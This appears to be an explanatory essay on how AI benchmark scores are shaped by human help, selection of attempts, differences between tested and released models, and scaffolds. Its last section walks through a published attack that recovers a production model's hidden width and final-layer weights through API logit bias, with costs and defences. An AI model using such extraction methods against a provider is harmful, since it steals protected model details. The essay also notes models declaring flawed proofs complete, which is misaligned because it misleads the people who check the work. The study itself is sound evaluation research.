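Staff also ran exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT for "verification, formatting, and style". Formatting and style don't affect whether a proof is correct, but verification may have led to corrections. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that models used in another attempt at First Proof could spot errors in proofs they couldn't produce themselves. If ChatGPT found errors that the internal model then fixed, both models and the people who passed messages between them deserve credit.

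For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. It didn't say which problems, or how many attempts "a few" meant. If the model had a 30% chance of solving a problem on each of three independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof would be about 66%.

The people selecting the proofs also made mistakes. On 14 February, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI had concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. A month later, the other five proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, still appeared to be correct (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own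 future*).

OpenAI ran the model on all ten problems and published all ten attempts, including the failures. Its post doesn't give the computing cost or mention whether the model could search the web.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving this account and for volunteering that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". It could have published five good proofs without mentioning retries or selection, and outsiders would then know little about the help its model received. The evidence supports the claim that an unreleased OpenAI model, with some expert steering, produced about five correct research-level proofs in roughly a week, which was impressive at the time. It doesn't show how many the model would have produced alone. OpenAI's researchers later devised a prompting method to replace the human steps, but had tried it on only one proof when The Stack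 reported on it.

Google DeepMind took a stricter approach. Its staff pasted the questions unchanged into Aletheia, an AI agent built on Gemini, and did not intervene while it worked. They ran two versions of the agent on different base models and chose the answer they preferred for each problem. By their own assessment, one version solved four problems, the other solved five, and the chosen answers solved six, so choosing between only two answers added one or two problems to the score. Two of the seven experts consulted about one of those six proofs considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that they used their own expertise to choose, and warned that having experts pick from many attempts could give a "potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's capability.

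Human help is still legitimate. Armstrong and colleagues prompted their models repeatedly, often because a model had declared a flawed proof complete, and said they had solved two problems, subject to further checks. They argued that it is short-sighted to conclude from one failed prompt that AI can't do research mathematics. That is a good argument about what mathematicians can achieve with AI, but First Proof was testing what AI could achieve on its own.

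OpenAI and Google had together solved perhaps eight problems, at least partially, while efforts with public models had solved three. Howlett's March article suggested that the companies might have had better models, better scaffolds or undisclosed human input. The organisers couldn't tell from the submissions which of these explained the gap. For the next batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test themselves and published the costs and logs.

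### When the tested model is not the released one

Customers may learn little from even a well-documented test if the developer sells them something other than what was tested. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3 with unusually high scores on two benchmarks. One was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the preview at two settings on 100 private tasks (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

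| Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The higher score required about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize noted that it could pay a person roughly $5 to solve a task. OpenAI said it had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

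OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it wasn't the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize then tested the released model, which scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

The other benchmark was FrontierMath, which consists of several hundred unpublished, expert-level mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced in December that o3 could solve more than 25% of them using a great deal of computing. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or a different subset of the problems. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI may well have reported the December scores accurately, but a customer who relied on them in April would have expected too much.

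Meta's Llama 4 led to a similar dispute that same month. Its model Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Users who tried Maverick elsewhere were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. This may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had mentioned this version in its launch materials, and responded that it experiments with many custom variants. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when the site added it.

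Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private variants on the site and published only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The site didn't require developers to publish every result, and it didn't guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available through its developer's API.

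Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good. Suppose Meta had entered 27 identical models, and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would, on average, be about 20 points above their true rating.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that a simulated gain of more than 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the calculation above gives for a standard error of about 5 points. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote, and that a benchmark should help developers pick a variant that really is better. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer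 could use it. Some of the critics had a stake too, since they worked at Cohere, a company that enters its own models.

Fresh votes correct for luck, as LMArena said, but only if the same model stays on the leaderboard. They can't correct for differences between a special chat version and the one customers receive, or for tuning to please the site's voters if those voters want something different from other users. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three.

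The site has since adopted rules against some of these practices. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a model listed shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, the site removes the model until it can test the public version. It also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once testing of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it. ARC Prize also changed its reporting and now requires a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside performance.

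Arena still lets developers test several private variants before a release, and its rules set no fixed limit on the number. Arena sends the results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant before testing is complete.

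## Separating the model's ability from the scaffold's

Two people can test the same released model on the same tasks, with one attempt at each, and get very different scores because they run it in different scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, treats an agent as a model plus its scaffold. In its account, the scaffold determines what the model sees, how much of the history stays in view, when the model runs again, which actions it can take, where the system stores its work and how it catches errors. Changing any of these can change the score without any change to the model's weights.

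### How a scaffold raises performance

The simplest help a scaffold can give a model is memory. Each call to a model starts from whatever text the scaffold supplies, so anything the model worked out in an earlier call is lost unless the scaffold sends it back. Suppose a model works out that the red tile in a puzzle opens the door. If the scaffold keeps only the move and discards the reasoning trace, the model has to discover the rule again on its next turn.

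Long tasks overflow the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A crude scaffold then deletes the oldest text, which may include the discovery about the red tile. A better one replaces the history with a summary. OpenAI calls this compaction.

Some scaffolds also let the model write and run programs to do long calculations and exhaustive searches, which language models do slowly and unreliably on their own. Others add a checking loop, in which a second call looks for errors in the first answer and a third tries to fix them. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that a basic language model, given an unsolved mathematics problem, tends to reply that it's too hard or make up a solution. Companies and academics get around this by having other models check its work and prompt it to keep trying.

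A scaffold can also run many attempts in parallel. It may then pick one, which raises the selection problems behind pass@*k*, or have the model write a new answer that draws on several. Finally, it can call other models. This differs from the other kinds of help because another company's model adds knowledge from its own training, whereas a retained reasoning trace contains only what the first model wrote.

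### Why many calls can do what one call cannot

It's a little odd that a model capable of advanced mathematics can benefit from a loop that a first-year programming student could write. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

Suppose the task is to determine whether any route leads from junction *s* to junction *t* on a map of one-way streets with *N* junctions. The scaffold queries the model only about whether a street runs directly from one named junction to another, which the model can look up. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, starting with *s*. For each one, it uses these queries to find the junctions that street connections lead to directly, and adds them to the list. The answer is yes if *t* appears on the list, and no if the list stops growing first. This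 takes at most *N*² questions and a few bits of memory per junction, so a map with 1,000 junctions takes at most a million trivial questions.

A model answering in a single call must decide from the whole map at once. Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth, with gates that can take majority votes, can compute anything that such a network computes in one pass. Complexity theorists call the problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, and TC⁰ is widely believed not to contain all of NL. If that belief is right, no training could enable a fixed-depth network to answer correctly for every map in one pass.

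Gai and colleagues show that a very short reasoning trace doesn't help. They allow a trace of about *c* log₂ *n* symbols, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any constant. If the alphabet has *a* symbols, the number of possible traces is about

*a*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *a*),

which is only a polynomial in *n*. A circuit of reasonable size can therefore check every possible trace side by side and accept if one of them is valid. This makes the circuit only two layers deeper, so it still belongs to TC⁰.

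The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture and concerns the worst maps rather than typical ones. It also allows only tiny traces. Doubling the number of junctions lengthens the permitted trace by only about 2*c* symbols, while today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. With a long enough trace, a model can do the scaffold's computation itself. Still, the theorem shows that a scaffold can add computing power that a single pass lacks, even when the scaffold contains no information about the subject.

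An experiment on competition mathematics shows the same trade-off. Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with its reasoning mode off, in a scaffold that collects many attempts and repeatedly merges them into new solutions. A single attempt was right about 31% of the time, and the scaffold, using 85 calls to the model, was right 43.6% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on records of the scaffold's successful runs to see whether one pass could reproduce the procedure. The trained copies' accuracy levelled off near 36%. A version with more than twice as many parameters closed the gap after the same training. In a separate test on arithmetic, a model that had learned to write out nearly every step matched a scaffold's performance on its own.

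A scaffold can therefore replace a larger model or a longer reasoning trace, but not reliably. Scaffolds of up to seven calls produced no clear gain with QED-Nano, a small model that its developers had trained intensively on olympiad proofs.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, the organisation that tested OpenAI's o3 on its earlier visual puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline.

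OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

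ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for a later model on a different, "semi-private" set of games. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
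|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% (about $26,100) | 98.6% (about $17,300) |
| xhigh | 59.3% (about $37,300) | 98.4% (about $18,100) |
| high | 54.8% (about $40,700) | 99.9% (about $18,800) |
| medium | 38.6% (about $48,100) | 98.4% (about $19,300) |
| low | 17.5% (about $38,200) | 98.0% (about $21,300) |
| none | 35.2% (about $49,800) | 96.7% (about $23,500) |

ARC Prize's headline compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but the two scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scaffold raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third.

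Only a comparison between two runs of one model with different scaffolds, on the same games at the same effort, isolates the scaffold's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 percentage points on the public games, and GPT-6 Astra gained about 36 on the semi-private ones, so an average of those gains would describe neither model on either set. Saying that better scaffolding took OpenAI's models from 13.3% to 99.9% would be a worse mistake, because it would credit the scaffold with whatever OpenAI gained by building a new model. GPT-6 Astra also came so close to the maximum that an even better scaffold could hardly have raised its score.

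The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where the adapter raised the model's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". At that setting the model should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, so much of the benefit for GPT-6 Astra may have come from keeping a better record of the game rather than from keeping the reasoning. Effort also has a large effect on the Standard scores but barely changes the adapter scores. A buyer who saw only the Standard column would think this model needs a lot of expensive reasoning to play well.

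Each organisation has a good argument for its own scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keep that reasoning and continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long. Its products run the models that way, so a test that removes these features measures a configuration few customers would choose. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface. It points out that the Standard scaffold supplies all the information a player needs, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

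An identical scaffold can still favor some models over others, because discarding private reasoning hurts a model more if its developer trained it to depend on that reasoning. With provider adapters, if two companies each use their own memory software, the difference between their scores might come from that software. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's interface preserves, so it can confirm that the adapter works but not exactly what the adapter feeds back to the model.

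ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is better than choosing one, because a reader couldn't predict either score from the other. The Standard score measures how well GPT-6 Astra does when it has to keep its own notes, and the adapter score measures how well it does for a developer who uses OpenAI's interface.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a more elaborate scaffold, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to navigate, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the human baseline, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

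### First Proof: what an extra $3,000 bought

After the informal February round, in which OpenAI's unreleased model took part, the First Proof organisers designed a second round they could control. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level mathematics, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

As Abouzaid and colleagues explain, the organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Every system had 24 hours to work without human help and could use only publicly available models. The organisers gave the proofs animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. Two or three specialists graded each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two grades counted as passes.

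One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. Another was ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used the same model. In October 2026 the organisers ran a third batch with new problems, proofs of up to 12 pages and a penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's entry was now GPT-6 Astra, which the new version of ProofCouncil also used.

| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost |
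|---|---|---|---|
| Second, June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Second, June | ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,186 |
| Third, October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| Third, October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |

The June scores are inferred from the October announcement, First Proof (2026). In June, Howlett gave ranges of four to five and six to seven because some proofs were borderline between needing minor and major revisions.

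In both rounds, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than OpenAI's model did alone. Each additional solution cost about $1,500 in June and $930 in October. ProofCouncil's spending included $951 on a metric geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress.

These results are good evidence that the ProofCouncil system is better than a single query to OpenAI's model, but they don't show how much the scaffold contributed. In June, ProofCouncil could also consult GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the October version used Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a Pro version. The entry without ProofCouncil used only the ordinary version, at maximum effort. The extra solutions might have come from the way ProofCouncil organises its work, from another company's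 model, or from the Pro version.

A technical fault also stopped ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to one of the June problems, and each system ran only once. If ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra were equally good, and only one of them solved each of two problems, ProofCouncil would get both by luck a quarter of the time. A similar lead in June makes luck a less likely explanation, but ten problems are too few to measure the size of the advantage.

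Even the "model alone" may include a scaffold. Howlett writes that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "isn't really one model at all" but several, combined in an opaque framework. Howlett doesn't attribute this description to OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily confirm it because undisclosed components are hard to detect. If the description is right, the June comparison was between a hidden scaffold and a larger, visible one around it. The $117 would then already have paid for some of the checking and persistence that people credit to ProofCouncil.

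Other entries show that an elaborate scaffold does not guarantee good results. In October, Humanize, a scaffold around the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the problems. In June, a timeout or similar fault corrupted at least four calls by Momus, Princeton's scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its weak results reflect the problems with that run more than Gemini's ability.

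In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own scaffold, Ansatz, on the June problems and counted a pass on all ten, compared with four for a system labelled Plain. However, models rather than human experts did the grading, and one of the passes was for a partial result. Abouzaid and colleagues rejected a June proof from another scaffold because it rested on a false lemma, the kind of mistake an AI grader might miss.

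### What controlled comparisons have found

Researchers can better estimate the scaffold's own effect by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The results so far seem to conflict.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second writes a complete plan before acting, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting data and ran each question three times.

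On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

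The way the scaffolds organised the work may not account for all of the 28 points, because their tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to control costs, and a separate planning step may help a model much more when it can't plan in a reasoning trace.

The smallest gaps could be mostly noise. Even if three scaffolds are equally good, chance will usually separate the best score from the worst. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, that gap would average about 5 points.

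*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice of model. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in one standard scaffold scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%, a gain of 9.5 points. On a smaller coding test, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in one scaffold and 12% in another.

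These differences are real, but Zhang and colleagues gathered many of them from public leaderboards and from reports by people who had improved a scaffold. People rarely report a new scaffold that changed nothing, so the collection probably exaggerates the typical effect. It still shows that a comparison between two agents can be badly wrong if nobody discloses the scaffolds.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a cleaned-up version of the coding benchmark, reports much smaller effects. The researchers ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks.

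| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, the task 32%, and most of the rest was variation between individual runs.

That 0.3% makes scaffolds sound less important than they are, because it is a share of the variance in individual pass/fail results. Suppose one scaffold passes 45% of tasks and another 55%, a 10-point difference that would reorder most leaderboards. The overall pass rate is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the scaffold accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total variance.

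Zhang and colleagues use a different measure. They look at average benchmark scores and divide their variance into three parts:

variance of scores = model + scaffold + interaction.

The interaction is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. On this measure, in the figures from Dan and colleagues, the model accounts for about 80% of the variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%. The model still matters most, but the scaffold no longer looks negligible.

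The choice of models and tasks explains more of the disagreement. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, so a better scaffold had little room to help. Most of the variance between models came from Inkling, which was clearly weaker. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and the order of those two does depend on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 led in Pi and trailed in the other two scaffolds, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain most of them.

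The scaffolds that Dan and colleagues chose also resembled one another. All three let the model run commands in the software repository, and the models had a context window of a million tokens, so memory was unlikely to limit their scores. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, one scaffold discarded information that the model needed. The studies are consistent if the choice among competent scaffolds usually has a modest effect, while a scaffold that lacks something essential can ruin a score. This may not hold for every model, since Inkling's results differed by 7.5 points between scaffolds that worked well for the other two models.

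A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its score much. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its success rates in the two scaffolds were within two points of each other.

### How to run a crossed test

Running every model in every scaffold separates the two effects. The invented scores below show why this is worth the expense.

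| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 50% | 54% | 4 |

B scores ten points higher than A in the plain scaffold, but readers would conclude that A is ten points better if A's developer published 60% and B's developer published 50%. Averaged over both scaffolds, the models are only two points apart, while the checking loop adds an average of 12 points. A gets most of that gain, perhaps because it makes more mistakes that a checker can catch. No single ranking of A and B is correct for both scaffolds, so a tester should report all four scores.

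Everything else should stay the same in every cell of the table, including the tasks, tools, effort settings, time limits and graders. If one scaffold has a web browser and another doesn't, the test should treat the browser as a separate factor. Individual features should be separate factors too. OpenAI changed two settings on ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction, and published scores for the original and new configurations. To find out what each setting contributed, a tester would also need a run with each change alone.

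The test also needs to control for spending. In October, the price of ProofCouncil's run would have paid for 52 runs of GPT-6 Astra. A fair comparison would give GPT-6 Astra 52 attempts at each problem and have it choose one proof to submit, without help from a human expert. If it then solved nine problems, ProofCouncil's advantage would come from spending more rather than from its design. A version of ProofCouncil limited to OpenAI's models would show how much Claude and Gemini had added.

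A small crossed test can easily mislead. With 100 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two models' gains depends on four scores, so its standard error is about 10 points if their errors are independent. In the invented example, the 16-point difference between A's gain and B's could be due to chance. Repeating runs and using the same tasks for every combination of model and scaffold both reduce the error.

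A cheaper design uses one scaffold for every model. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open mathematics problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AIs the same published scaffold and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. The comparison ranks the models fairly under those conditions, but another scaffold might change the order.

With a closed model, even the full crossed design is limited, because the tester can vary the scaffold on the outside but can't remove any scaffold that the provider runs behind its interface. "Model A" in the table is therefore the barest configuration that the provider sells.

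### Whose capability is it?

Some people think a scaffolded score is the only one that matters, while others think it makes a model look better than it is. The first group has a strong practical case, because customers buy a working system and don't care which part of it finds a bug. Mathematicians also use tools, such as paper, and nobody thinks less of their ability for it. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude that research claims should be judged by the whole workflow, including its exact versions, tools, costs and human contributions.

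The theorem about route-finding supports this view too. The scaffold in that example has no information about the map, and the model can only look up a street, but together they can solve a problem that the model probably can't solve in one pass. That ability belongs to the combination, and it would be strange to call it fake.

The sceptics are right that a model can't necessarily do alone what it can do with a scaffold. A hospital that reads about ProofCouncil's nine solutions and then subscribes to GPT-6 Astra will get the model without the scaffold. Someone who wants to predict how a model will do on a new task also needs to know whether it will still have the scaffold, and whether the scaffold will suit the task.

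Asking where the useful information came from helps separate the model's ability from the scaffold's. Retained reasoning adds no outside information, because the model wrote it, so it's fair to credit the model with most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the maze programs in PRO-LONG, although it needed a computer to run them. If an engineer had written a maze solver and put it in the scaffold, much of the credit would belong to the engineer. And if Claude found the key step in a ProofCouncil proof, the proof would be poor evidence of what OpenAI's model can do. First Proof publishes the logs, so someone could check which model found the step, but companies that test their own closed systems usually don't publish theirs.

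A plain score can mislead just as badly by understating what a model can do. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, though the same model could reach 98.6% for less money. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. The best scaffolded result matters more than the average one for judging misuse, because an attacker can choose the scaffold.

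A scaffolded score is a fair measure of a system at a stated cost. It overstates the model's ability only when someone leaves the scaffold out of the description, which headlines and product names make more likely. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, which used Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. It would be inaccurate to report that GPT-6 Astra solved nine.

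The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so a model may no longer need outside software to prompt these steps. In June, ProofCouncil needed $3,186 and several companies' models to solve seven First Proof problems. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem, at about a ninetieth of the cost. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but it suggests that an expensive scaffold can show early what a later model will do without one.

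## Inferring what runs behind the interface

A crossed test can't separate the components a provider runs on its own servers, but outsiders can still learn something about them from the API's scores, prices, delays and mistakes. A little of this evidence is close to proof, but most of it has several possible explanations.

### Measuring a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right.

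Before it picks a token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while a hidden vector usually has a few thousand numbers. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, (*a*, *b*). Suppose its matrix produces the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An outsider sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

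| Prompt | Scores of the four tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The second row isn't a multiple of the first, so the hidden vector must contain at least two numbers. But the third row is twice the second minus the first. If every further prompt gives a row that is a combination of the first two, the outsider can conclude that the hidden vector has exactly two numbers, unless the chosen prompts happen to be very unusual. The number of independent rows is the rank of the table, and it can't exceed *h*.

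On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, new prompts added independent rows of scores until there were about 2,048. Because of rounding errors, no real row is an exact combination of others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the scores' variation along successive independent directions dropped sharply.

OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 10 and an obscure one has −5. A bias of 20 raises the obscure token's score to 15 and puts it in the top five. Its reported log probability is then 5 higher than the other token's, so subtracting the bias shows that its real score is 15 lower. An outsider could reconstruct all the scores by repeating this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a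 time.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, both up to an unknown linear transformation. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

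The length of the hidden vector, or the model's width, is only a rough guide to the model's size. GPT-2 XL is 1,600 wide and has about 1.5 billion parameters, while Pythia-1.4B is wider but has slightly fewer parameters. The attack also doesn't reveal how many layers the model has or what software surrounds it.

OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues proposed forbidding requests that use both a bias and log probabilities, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. An attacker with only the bias can still work out a token's score from how much bias it takes to make that token the most likely one. A provider could also fake the result by padding the final layer with small random dimensions, which is how Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide when it is 768. Measurements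 of models whose owners expect the attack therefore deserve less trust than the ones from 2024.

### Estimating size from price, speed and knowledge

Without the scores, outsiders have to estimate a model's size indirectly. One approach uses speed, because a server has to read the weights it is using from memory to produce a token. Suppose a server can read 20 trillion bytes a second, and the API delivers 100 tokens a second. It can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token, which allows 200 billion parameters at one byte each, or 400 billion if the provider has rounded them to half a byte. The model could be bigger still, because the provider may also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. Estimates from price require all these guesses and one more about the profit margin. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty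 of such methods at a factor of two or more.

Li instead estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year. If there are 500 plausible years, storing the right one takes about log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that stored a billion such dates would therefore need at least 2.25 billion parameters, however well its developer had trained it.

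Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval is about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters has an interval of about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

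That is less precise than the estimates from price and speed, as Li acknowledges, but it doesn't depend on guesses about hardware. The two approaches also measure different things. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Speed depends mostly on the parameters in use, while knowledge depends more on the total. Among the mixtures that Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, and parameters in use explained 41%. An estimate of 100 billion parameters from speed and one of a trillion from knowledge may therefore both be right for the same model.

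*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size using memorised passages from well-known texts instead of obscure facts. The method gives a lower bound on a model's size and a test of which of two models is larger. When Nikolić applied it to closed models, it recovered the size order of products within companies' ranges. The results also suggested that some developers had made their models much bigger from one generation to the next, while others had kept theirs within a strict size limit.

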